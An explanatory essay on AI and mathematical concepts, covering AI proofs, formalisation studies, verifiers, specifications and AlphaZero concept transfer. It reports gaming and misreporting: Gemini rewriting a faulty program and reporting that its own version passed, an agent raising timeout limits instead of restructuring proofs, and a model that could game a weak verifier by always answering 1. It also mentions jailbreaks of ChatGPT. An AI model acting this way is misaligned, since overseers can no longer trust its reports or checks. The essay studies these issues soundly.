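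A stronger test would give a system only the mathematics known by some date, such as 1910, and have it score many candidate definitions. The test would then check whether a later success, such as Hausdorff's 1914 definition of a topological space, ranked near the top. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest training AI systems on the history of mathematics, with dates, which would make such tests possible. The candidates would also have to include definitions that failed, but formal libraries contain few of those.

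## Whether strong AI results arrive as new definitions

During 2026, AI systems solved several problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades without success, so people can now examine the solutions. A solution might introduce a new explicit concept, as Euler's answer to the Königsberg problem in effect introduced degree. It might also combine known concepts that nobody had brought together, or be a long argument whose auxiliary definitions are of little use elsewhere.

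One proof can combine these. It can also take years to find out whether a new concept is useful elsewhere, and most of these proofs are less than a year old. But mathematicians have already formed opinions, and a few groups have looked closely at what the systems produced.

### What solving a conjecture used to show

Mathematicians reward theorems far more than definitions. Bessis made his name by proving the K(π,1) conjecture, but he considers his Definition 9.3 a better piece of work than the proof. He argues that rewarding theorems worked for a long time because solving a famous conjecture almost guaranteed that the solver had found a new concept. People find theorem-proving so hard, in his view, that they could only make progress by patiently building concepts. An AI system may not have to, so its success no longer guarantees that it has found a new concept.

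Solving a famous problem doesn't guarantee a new definition, since Helfgott and Zhang solved famous problems without one. How strongly a solution is evidence of a new concept depends on how often the solver could have succeeded without one. A system that searches further than any person, or has read far more, will more often succeed without a new concept, so its solutions are weaker evidence of one.

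Reading may matter as much as searching. When a mathematician develops a concept that happens to solve a problem someone posed in another field, the solution is available to anyone who notices the connection. Bessis calls the stock of unnoticed connections the Overhang and expects it to be gigantic. A professional typically reads a few hundred papers out of millions, while a language model can train on all of them. Bessis thinks a good model might have spotted the resemblance between his Definition 9.3 and the older construction in K-theory before he knew where his work was leading.

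Recombining known ideas can take the place of new definitions, but it can also create a need for them. John McKay observed that 196,883 + 1 = 196,884, where 196,883 comes from the study of a huge group called the Monster and 196,884 comes from modular forms, a kind of highly symmetric function. Richard Borcherds won a Fields Medal in 1998 for proving that the two subjects are related. He needed new concepts for the proof, including vertex algebras, which he had defined himself.

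### Counterexamples and borrowed methods

The August 2026 essay *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security) sorts the AI results up to then into two groups. Some are counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, and others apply known techniques where no expert had thought to use them.

The Jacobian conjecture is in the first group. Neither stating it nor checking a counterexample requires a new concept. It concerns maps given by polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The determinant of this map's partial derivatives is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y), undoes it. The conjecture was that polynomials can undo any map for which this determinant is a nonzero constant. A single map that has such a determinant but sends two different points to the same place would refute it. Finding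 such a map is hard, but checking one is a calculation. According to the essay, the AI system seems to have found its counterexample through a mixture of learned intuition and extensive search.

The unit distance problem is a case where a known technique helped. The task is to place n points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly 1 apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, a point away from the edge has four others at distance 1. With spacing 1/5 it has twelve, because 3² + 4² = 5² gives eight more. Erdős used grids of this kind in 1946 and conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every ε > 0, the number of pairs is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this using algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers. The essay argues that an expert in that field who looked for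 a counterexample would probably have found one. But most people were trying to prove the conjecture, and such an expert had no particular reason to work on it.

The essay concludes that no AI system had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem, but predicts that one will, probably "sooner rather than later". After OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came out a few weeks later, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University still saw no leaps of creativity that "really involve creating new mathematics", as The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026) reports. In the same article, Benjamin Antieau of Northwestern University credits other mathematicians with developing, over many years, the approach that OpenAI's system followed.

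King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, writes that getting a system to invent concepts its designers did not specify has been an unsolved challenge since Lenat's AM. There is reason for some caution about mathematicians' testimony, because they have an interest in finding something that machines cannot do. But Abouzaid had just helped run one of the most careful tests of AI on research problems.

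### First Proof

That test belongs to a project called First Proof, in which mathematicians give AI systems questions from their own research whose answers they have proved but not published. The first ten questions came out in February 2026, and anyone could try them. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto estimated that AI systems had solved between six and eight across all attempts. In his essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, which Bessis quotes, Litt writes that the mathematicians often developed useful new objects and terminology in their solutions, while the models "usually just plow ahead". He could not tell what the main ideas were in many of the correct AI solutions.

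In the same month, Litt wrote that the technology was very likely "bigger than the computer", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues tested four systems under stricter conditions: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs by academic teams that call public models. Each system had up to 24 hours to work on ten new problems without human help. Thirty experts refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had produced them. Seven problems received at least one solution that was correct or needed only minor revisions. Attempts at two others might be repairable with substantial work. No system made real progress on the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry.

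Abouzaid and colleagues report arguments that differed from the human proofs on three problems. One of these problems was about random processes in differential equations, and its solution impressed the referees. On another problem, three systems succeeded by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published. Several solutions to this problem used his technical terms and labels without citing him, and the useful concepts in them were plainly his.

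The design of the test made new concepts unlikely. Every problem had to have a human proof of at most eight pages, and a problem that needs a new theory would rarely have a proof that short. So the small number of new concepts in these solutions is weak evidence of what the systems would do on a problem that needed them.

Abouzaid and colleagues write that finding good conjectures and definitions is at least as important as proving things, but say they have no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure whether an AI system can produce useful definitions. First Proof evaluates proofs because referees know how to grade them.

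### Grothendieck's vanishing theorem

In one study, an expert graded the definitions. For *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) had an AI agent formalise a theorem of Grothendieck's, then reviewed the code as if it were a contribution to Mathlib. The title refers to "sorry", the word that marks a missing proof in Lean.

The theorem is about sheaves. A sheaf F on a space X assigns data to each open region, such as the continuous functions on it, in such a way that pieces that agree where they overlap fit together. The cohomology groups H¹(X, F), H²(X, F) and so on measure obstacles to building data on the whole space out of local pieces. The dimension of X is the length of the longest chain of suitable closed sets inside one another. For example, a point inside a curve inside a surface gives dimension 2. For spaces in which closed sets cannot keep shrinking for ever, and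 sheaves of abelian groups, the theorem is that

Hⁿ(X, F) = 0 whenever n > dim X.

Ilin and Nugent gave the statement and a textbook proof to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent had to build a lot of machinery that Mathlib lacked. It completed a proof of about 5,000 lines in nine active days, from 27 March to 4 April 2026. They call this remarkable and write that it was impossible a year earlier.

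One of them, an expert on Lean and Mathlib, then spent a week reading the code. He judged that exactly one of the 62 definitions the agent had written was done correctly. It describes how a closed set sits inside a space. Mathlib already had the counterpart for open sets, and the agent had probably copied its design.

The other 61 had a variety of faults:

- The agent defined finitely generated subsheaves only for abelian groups on a topological space. The idea makes sense much more widely, and anyone who needs the general version would have to transfer every theorem to it, which can be harder than starting again.
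- It made a named definition out of "n is less than the dimension of X", where the sign < would do. Lean's automation works by matching the written form of a statement, so the new name can stop it from finding a step it would otherwise have found.
- It gave a long name mentioning cohomology to something that has nothing to do with cohomology and is equivalent to an existing Mathlib definition.
- It introduced the name familyMap for an operation that Mathlib already had, saving one character each time. With enough uses, the compression formula would still give this definition a positive score.

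The agent, now running both Claude and OpenAI's Codex, spent about two weeks working through a checklist based on the review. It did well on specific requests. It removed an unnecessary restriction on the objects some theorems covered. Where it had proved only "if x = 0 then y = 0" because the next step needed no more, it now proved x = y. Beyond those requests, it made a few artificial changes but did not find other theorems that needed the same treatment.

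The second review found no noticeable improvement in the definitions. The reviewer had also asked for a convenient set of basic theorems about cohomology, so that later proofs would not have to refer back to its definition. The agent added a theorem whenever a proof required one, which produced a file of almost 800 lines, whereas a person would have looked for a few general properties. The agent did better on the simpler notion of dimension. Ilin and Nugent take this as a sign that it can design well when the instructions are specific enough.

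They attribute the difference to whether a request came with a clear test of completion. The agent could confirm that it had renamed a file or generalised a theorem, but it had no way within the project to check whether a definition would suit somebody else's theorem in five years. A separate stage rewarded it for shortening the code, which removed some redundancy but did not lead to better definitions.

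The study covers one theorem, and its only reviewer is also an author. Its models date from early 2026, but on ReuseBench newer models often wrote definitions that supported later work, especially when people had first clarified the wording. The agent was following a textbook and nobody asked it for new concepts, so the study is about packaging known ones. The reviewer applied the standards of a library that people read, but Ilin and Nugent accept that code like this might serve an agent that searches a large collection of results.

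Such collections are growing quickly. Ilin and Nugent cite a system by Rammal and colleagues (2026), in which thousands of agents turned 26 textbooks into more than 45,000 formal declarations. If the declarations average ten lines each, one expert reviewing at the pace of the Grothendieck study would need about 90 weeks.

### The dispute over sphere packing

A larger formalisation, of results on sphere packing, led to a public quarrel early in 2026. The sphere packing problem is to find how densely equal balls can fill space. Maryna Viazovska proved in 2016 that the answer in eight dimensions is π⁴/384, or about 25 percent. Earlier work had shown that a function with certain properties would settle the question, and she constructed one. She also helped solve the 24-dimensional case, and received a Fields Medal in 2022. The company Math Inc used AI to formalise both results in about 200,000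 lines of Lean.

Members of the Lean community had been working on the same formalisation for years. According to Bessis, Math Inc joined the effort, drew on what the others had learned, went silent, and then announced that it had finished. One complaint was that the company had taken the credit for being first, leaving little for anyone who cleaned up the result. Patrick Massot, an expert in formalisation, warned that AI companies would turn the area into a "giant radioactive wasteland" and advised young people to choose less glamorous projects.

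The other complaint was that nobody could build on the code. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich calls turning a one-off formalisation into general, reusable mathematics "canonization". This can mean changing the definitions and sometimes the theorem. Bessis thinks frontier models had almost no ability to do this. He expects formal mathematics to split into a layer that people understand and a layer he calls Mathslop, which contains results known to be correct through proofs that no human has ever understood.

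Bessis clearly sympathizes with the volunteers, but nobody in his account disputes that the proof is correct, and both complaints hold even if it is. The new idea was Viazovska's function, and the AI system contributed a long verified argument with few parts that others could use.

Jeremy Avigad, who directs a US institute for computer-aided mathematics, witnessed the dispute and described it in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*. He expects that AI will soon prove theorems better than people do. Bessis quotes his advice that mathematicians remember their strengths as problem solvers and "theory builders" and take charge of the technology instead of fighting it.

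### Results that brought something new

There are also cases in which mathematicians say that an AI system showed them something they had missed. Quanta Magazine describes one that began at Brown University in the autumn of 2025. Jordan Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and three colleagues were studying permutations, the possible orders of a set of cards. Certain swaps of two cards lead upwards from one order to another. The interval between two permutations consists of everything on an upward route between them. For three cards, the interval from 213 to 321 also contains 231 and 312, and these four form the corners of a square:

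213 → 231 → 321 and 213 → 312 → 321.

With more cards, the intervals become extremely complicated. The group wanted pairs of permutations with a large d-invariant, a number that roughly measures this complexity. They gave this search to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs and repeatedly modifies the best ones. It ran overnight and produced about 50 lines of code.

While trying to work out what the code did, Ellenberg noticed that it shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of 2. The group then found that the intervals in these cases were huge hypercubes (the higher-dimensional counterparts of squares and cubes), although nobody had asked for hypercubes. Williamson said that mathematicians had overlooked the structure for 50 years.

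Hypercubes are an old concept, and people recognised them in the output after the system had optimised the number they gave it. The discovery is therefore closest to a recombination. But it is the kind of discovery that often leads to definitions, because it gives mathematicians a reason to study permutations that bound hypercubes. By contrast, on a list of 67 other problems, AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known answer on 23 and matched it on 36. Those results were mostly better values of a quantity people had already chosen.

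Ravi Vakil of Stanford makes a stronger claim for an AI-generated proof. He and two colleagues were studying ways of placing a sphere inside certain spaces using polynomials, and had noticed that a pattern expected only as the degree of the polynomials goes to infinity seemed to appear much earlier. Two systems based on Google's Gemini model proved a simple case. Vakil said that this proof made clear a structure that had not been obvious, and that from it the group saw how a much more general argument should go. They sketched that argument and the AI filled in the details. Afterwards, Vakil did not think it was clear whether the idea was due to the group or to the model. Two of his collaborators on the proof worked for Google DeepMind at the time, though he did not.

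Sometimes a proof is new because it skips a step that everyone else takes. A question from 1966 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Since a 1935 paper by Erdős, everyone who worked on such sets had translated the problem into probability. GPT-5.4 Pro found a proof that works directly with the von Mangoldt function, Λ(n), which equals log p if n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise. Adding Λ(d) over all the divisors d of n gives log n. For 12, the divisors 2, 3 and 4 contribute log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log 12. This function dates from the nineteenth century, so the proof needed no new definition. A number theorist who had spent years on the question compared the discovery to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of their taste and habits.

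AI proofs do contain new definitions in the literal sense. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript, for instance, introduces its own terms. It is not yet clear whether other people will use them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* puts the number of significant results at 706. That figure counts statements with proofs, so the number of new concepts could be anywhere from none to hundreds.

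### Whether a stronger system needs fewer concepts

If people need concepts partly because they calculate slowly, as Asvin G. argues, a more powerful system might solve harder problems with fewer new definitions. A lack of new definitions would then not mean that the system was less capable.

How far extra computing power can replace concepts depends on how many options a solver has to consider at each step. With 100 options, a million times as much computing allows a search only three steps deeper, because 100³ is a million. A solver with a good sense of which steps are promising has fewer options to consider, so the same increase lets it search many more steps ahead.

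That sense may consist of what Asvin G. calls implicit concepts. If the AI system that refuted the Jacobian conjecture relied on learned intuition, some of what it had learned about such maps may never have appeared in writing. A model could have a useful concept and still produce a proof in which nobody can find it, so it is risky to infer from an unexplained proof that the system had no new idea.

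The Grothendieck study contains some evidence that machines need structure too. Lean stops checking a proof that takes too long, and the agent kept raising the limit instead of reorganising its proofs. After several days one of the researchers ordered it to make everything run within the standard limit. Removing the higher limits increased the number of gaps from three to 24. The agent closed them partly by dividing long proofs into lemmas, so it had needed at least that much structure, though not good definitions.

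Bessis argues that any mathematics, human or superhuman, will have to organise its results into reusable form because they would otherwise become too complex. His view is supported by how enormously nested definitions can shorten mathematics. But a machine could meet this need with definitions that suit its own memory and speed, and people might find them no easier to read than the code they replace.

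### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis was expected to require a conceptual advance. In March 2026 Terence Tao said mathematicians prize such problems partly because they are fairly sure a solution will require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Around the same time, Bessis imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the hypothesis that nobody could read, though he did not expect exactly this to happen. The proof that Alpöge found with Claude is more than eight times as long as the one Bessis imagined.

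Alpöge's description of the argument suggests a new combination of known methods. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement about equations modulo a prime, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov bounded the number of solutions by constructing a polynomial that has every solution as a repeated root. A nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting repetitions, so if each solution is repeated m times, there are at most D/m solutions.

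A root of a polynomial is repeated exactly when the derivative is also zero there. For example, 3 is a repeated root of (x − 3)² because the derivative, 2(x − 3), is zero at 3. Whole numbers have no useful counterpart to the derivative. If an operation on them obeyed the sum and product rules, the product rule would give 1′ = (1 · 1)′ = 1′ + 1′, so 1′ would be 0. By the sum rule, the derivative of every other whole number would then be 0 too.

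Alpöge says that he found a substitute, a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another, are decades old. International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested a length of √X, where X is a quantity in the argument. On this account, Claude made a crucial choice within Alpöge's main idea.

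But Alpöge also writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He has not mastered all the mathematics that Claude used, and he warns that his description of those parts, taken from a machine-written summary, might make no sense. Those parts could include the step that readers would most like to examine for a new concept.

Understanding AI says the proof is too long, broad and rough to tell yet whether it contains ideas that will help elsewhere. The code fills 175,187 files, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers are trying to turn it into shorter explanations. James Maynard said in December that nobody fully understood the proof, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If someone extracts a useful definition from the code, deciding whose idea it was may be as hard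 as in Vakil's case.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Vakil made public a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who claims to have proved the same theorem without AI. Experts are still checking the draft. If it is correct, mathematicians will be able to see which new concepts Masullo introduced to reach the theorem, and whether anything like them appears in the 17 million lines.

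## Whether people must judge a new definition before a verifier can be written

Mathematicians can take years to decide whether to adopt a new concept, and a poor one mostly wastes their time. A bad definition does more harm when it determines what an AI system may do. People who cannot follow a system's reasoning can still ask it for proofs and run a verifier, a procedure that checks each answer against a fixed specification and accepts or rejects it. But somebody has to supply the specification, and if the AI system does, people need a reason to accept the definitions in it.

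### Self-proving models

Users cannot judge from a model's average accuracy whether to trust a particular answer. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) therefore train models to prove to a verifier that each answer is correct. They use interactive proofs, in which the verifier can question the model before deciding whether to accept the answer.

Their definitions start from a function F\*, which gives the correct answer F\*(x) to every question x. A verifier V for F\* is an efficient program, possibly using random choices, with two properties:

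- **Completeness.** Some honest prover always gets V to accept the correct answer, whatever the question.
- **Soundness.** If y ≠ F\*(x), no prover can get V to accept y with probability greater than s, the soundness error.

Soundness holds even against a prover that knows V's code and has unlimited computing power. Amit and colleagues call the model's own success rate its Verifiability. If x comes from a distribution μ of questions and the model P answers y, this is

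Pr[V accepts y after its exchange with P].

A model with Verifiability β gives the correct answer with probability at least β − s, because V accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s.

They tested the idea on greatest common divisors. To prove that y is the greatest common divisor of x₁ and x₂, a model gives integers a and b with a·x₁ + b·x₂ = y. If y also divides both numbers, it must be their greatest common divisor, since anything that divides x₁ and x₂ divides a·x₁ + b·x₂. The soundness error is therefore zero. For 18 and 12, a model can prove the answer 6 with a = 1 and b = −1, but it cannot prove 3, because 18a + 12b is always a multiple of 6.

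A small model trained only to give answers was right 99.8 percent of the time for numbers up to 10,000, but gave no proofs. After training on examples of accepted proofs, a model proved 60.3 percent of its answers. This rose to 78.3 percent after further training that rewarded the model whenever the verifier accepted its proof. The best result, 96.0 percent, came from examples that also included intermediate steps of Euclid's method.

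All these guarantees are relative to F\*. Suppose someone specifies "common divisor" and forgets "greatest". The framework of Amit and colleagues covers this case because it also allows questions with several correct answers. A verifier that checks whether y divides both numbers is complete and sound for this specification. A model that always answers 1 has a Verifiability of 100 percent, and nothing in the framework would reveal the mistake. In their account, a person writes the verifier by hand and proves that it is sound for F\*, so the choice of F\* has to come first.

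The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*. Amit and colleagues count reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of the paper's training method. This makes the choice of F\* more important, because a model trained against the common-divisor verifier could learn to always answer 1.

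In later work, somebody still has to choose what the verifier should accept. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the verifier for self-proving models as fixed and manually specified. It adds that most work on verifying model outputs either uses verification for training or assumes that the checker judges correctly. Other researchers train the verifier as well, which *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) presents as a difference from self-proving models. But a trained verifier learns from examples or rewards, and somebody has to decide which answers those should favour.

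### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for systems that act in the world. In this plan, a world model describes mathematically how a system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can audit.

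The guarantee is relative to the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for error in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 90 percent when ε = 0.001 and n = 100. It is hard to see what the corresponding calculation would be for a specification. People can compare a world model's predictions with events, but no measurement shows how often a definition of "harm" differs from what people meant by the word.

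Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is not easy to formalise in general. They rank ways of obtaining a specification from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 0 is having no specification. Level 3 is writing one by hand for a limited property, which engineers already do routinely, for instance to stop robots colliding with things. At level 5, an AI system writes the parts of the specification and people audit every part. Level 7 is a specification that covers everything humans might want in all contexts.

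A machine would introduce its own definitions at Level 5, where the plan requires people to judge them. Dalrymple and colleagues also want collective deliberation to determine how much risk society accepts, which no verifier could decide.

### Criticism of specifications

People who work on formal verification often say that writing the specification is the hard part. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the program and the real world. The speaker calls the gap between each and the next a substantial difficulty for all kinds of formal methods.

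*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post by engineers who write formal proofs about software, gives the example of a proof that translating Python programs into Lean preserves their behaviour. The proof would be nearly useless if it assumed that every program eventually stops. The engineers also gave an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked for tests. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested the new version and reported that it had passed.

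A more detailed specification can close some gaps, but it also gives people more to read. A proof about a program may not cover the compiler that translates it or the chip that runs it. Including both makes the theorem's statement much longer, so checking the statement is itself difficult. The engineers still think the approach can work. They expect progress to come mainly from better ways to find out what people want and check that a specification expresses it, along with more secure proof checkers. They also say that academics are certain specification is hard but unsure why.

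Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes that people check the question and leave checking the answer to the verifier. He thinks people may not be able to outsource deciding what to ask. How much work this leaves them depends on how a machine's new concept relates to the questions they already have. This section considers four cases, using an argument about an invented robot rather than findings from the literature.

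### When the target is in old terms

A robot moves around a floor in steps. Each step takes it from (x, y) to (0.8x − 0.6y, 0.6x + 0.8y). It starts within one metre of (0, 0), and there is a wall at x = 2. People want a proof that no step takes it to the wall.

An AI system defines the "charge" of a position as x² + y² and proves that a step never changes it:

(0.8x − 0.6y)² + (0.6x + 0.8y)² = x² + y².

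The charge is at most 1 at the start, so it is always at most 1. Since x² can't be larger than the charge, x never exceeds 1.

A machine can check all of this. By the elimination argument, nobody needs to decide whether "charge" is a good concept, because it does not appear in the conclusion. People have to decide whether the formula describes the real robot and whether the wall is all they care about. They could have decided both, and someone could have written the verifier, before the AI system started work.

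### When a new term has consequences in old terms

Now suppose the system calls a controller "steady" if it meets a condition that takes forty pages to state. It proves that the robot's controller c₀ is steady, and that for every controller c,

Steady(c) ⇒ c never hits the wall, and c stops within two seconds of a stop command.

Together, the two proofs show that c₀ never hits the wall and that it stops on command. Both conclusions use only old terms, so people who want only these guarantees don't need to read the forty pages.

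People should still ask whether the list of consequences is long enough. A controller that never moves the robot also avoids the wall and stops on command. If people want a robot that can cross the room, they must also ask for a proof that it can. If they treat "steady" as a general mark of quality, for instance by buying any robot with a steady controller for use near a staircase, they are relying on the definition for something nobody has proved.

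Sometimes the system can also prove the converse, that every controller with the listed properties is steady. Then "steady" just means having those properties, and people can judge the list instead of the original definition.

### When a new term replaces the question

People may also want the robot to be safe around children without being able to say exactly what that means. The system proposes a definition, Safe\*, and proves that the robot satisfies it. Goldwasser and Micali did something similar when they replaced vague ideas of secrecy with semantic security.

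A machine can check that something satisfies Safe\*, that Safe\* implies the requirements people have already written down, and that certain robots known to be dangerous fail it. But people turned to Safe\* because their written requirements did not cover everything they wanted, so these checks do not settle whether to adopt it.

Dalrymple and colleagues give an example of such a replacement. It is hard to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world. They mention requiring instead that it never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. A chatbot with no beliefs about harm would satisfy this requirement whatever it told people. One has to know what the requirement was for to see the problem.

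In this case people do have to judge the definition before they rely on the result, but not necessarily before anyone writes a verifier. Once Safe\* is written in a formal language, a proof checker can check proofs about it, just as it can for Prime\*. Cryptographers often published a definition, used it and repaired it after someone found an attack. That was tolerable when they could replace a broken scheme. It is a bad approach if the first failure does irreversible harm, or if the definition is a training target, because training may push a system towards behaviour that the definition wrongly allows.

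If people ask another AI system to judge Safe\*, they may have little basis for deciding how far to trust it. The model that judged definitions for ReuseBench missed about a quarter of the bad ones, and the researchers knew this only because later results had shown which definitions were bad. A new notion of safety may not have such results.

### When there is no explicit definition

A system's insight may also stay in the weights of its neural network, the numbers that training adjusts, in which case there is no new definition to judge. A machine can still check the results if the target is stated in terms that are already defined. Dalrymple and colleagues note that their guarantees do not require anyone to understand the AI system, as long as the verifier can establish that its outputs meet the specification.

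Proving something general about the network itself is much harder. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* calls applying formal methods to the learned component a nonstarter. It cites research on toy models in which the computation needed for a proof grew almost as fast as the cube of the model's width. At that rate, doubling the width requires nearly eight times as much computation.

People then have to decide whether a record of good results is enough for their purpose. If not, they can try to learn the concept, which researchers have attempted in chess.

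### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the activity of its network, although it was never trained on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people do not have.

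The network turns each position into a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as another list, v, which gives each of those numbers a weight. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a v such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a worse one. They favoured solutions in which most of the weights are zero. A concept in this sense is something that AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of than the alternatives. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.)

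This produced many candidates, and two filters removed most of them:

- **Teachability.** Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.
- **Novelty.** They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct v more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the rest.

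Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the remaining concepts. Each was given three or four concepts, without names or definitions. They solved four puzzles for each concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
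| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead moves it to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king enough that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Chess players normally consider this a bad trade, and it would lose here without the pawn on h6.

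Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants. The later puzzles may have been easier by chance, and the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. All four studied AlphaZero's solutions, so the study had no control group. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero.

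The grandmasters appear to have learned to recognise examples of the concepts, but nobody produced a definition that a verifier could use. Schut and colleagues describe one concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that such labels oversimplify. They also admit that it may not be clear what examples of the concept behind the bishop move have in common.

Chess also has an agreed goal, since the rules determine who has won. A grandmaster who doubts one of AlphaZero's ideas can test it by playing the position out against a strong program. The study is therefore encouraging about concepts that help people reach a goal they already have, but it is much weaker evidence about concepts like Safe\*, which would change the goal.

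### New words for machine concepts

The chess study taught with examples instead of words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will eventually need new words for machine concepts, partly because old words mislead. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. That name suggests that the network's concept is the same as the human one. Hewitt and colleagues would write sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that the network's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has worked out.

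They also demonstrate a way to add words to a language model, which represents each word as a list of numbers. They use examples of preferred responses to find the numbers for a new word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. People can then use the word in ordinary prompts. Two of the new words stand for human concepts about the length and variety of responses. Another, good_M, stands for the model's own concept of a good response, and people can use it to see what the model rates highly.

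One objection is that a longer description in existing words can replace any new word. This resembles the elimination argument, and Hewitt and colleagues reply much as a mathematician might. They agree that such a description may be possible, but say it would be cumbersome and hard to combine with other words, as "house" is combined in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen once systems can do things that people can't, despite the more optimistic objection that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway. They think new words work best for concepts just beyond what someone already understands, which is also why the chess study recruited champions.

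Hewitt and colleagues distinguish having a word for a concept from understanding it. The difference matters for a verifier because someone could write "every response must be good_M" in a specification and let the network determine what good_M means. The verifier would then check the model against the model's own standard, which people could name without having judged it.

### Searching for counterexamples to a definition

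People may find single cases easier to judge than a general definition. Students who could not say what a polyhedron was could still see that something was wrong with the picture frame. So other AI systems could look for cases that expose a bad definition. No experiment seems to have tried this on a new definition of safety, and what follows is reasoning about how it might go:

1. The first system proposes a definition D.
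2. Another system searches for an object that satisfies D but that people would probably reject, and proves that the object satisfies D.
3. A proof checker confirms the proof.
4. People examine the object. If they reject it, D is too broad.

The same method can reveal that D is too narrow, if the search looks for objects that people accept but D excludes.

The method works well when a case is small and people agree about it. For example, a search could have produced the encryption scheme that sends half of every message unencrypted, and people would have rejected it even if they knew no cryptography. For harder cases, people could listen to a debate in which two AI systems argue for opposite verdicts before a judge.

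Some cases remain too hard for people to judge. Before they saw AlphaZero's solutions, world champions chose its move in only a quarter of the puzzles. Preferring another move doesn't necessarily mean rejecting AlphaZero's, but the result suggests that even the best human judges can be wrong about single cases when a system is much stronger than they are. If people reject an object that satisfies D, the mistake may be theirs rather than a flaw in D. In chess they can find out by playing on, but they can't do this with a plan whose effects will take thirty years to appear.

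A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Suppose people examine 300 cases drawn at random from those that will arise in use, and accept them all. If 1 percent of cases were bad, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the true rate is probably below 1 percent. But even a rate of 0.1 percent would mean 1,000 bad cases in a million uses. This estimate also depends on random sampling, so it does not apply when a system searches specifically for bad cases and finds none. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

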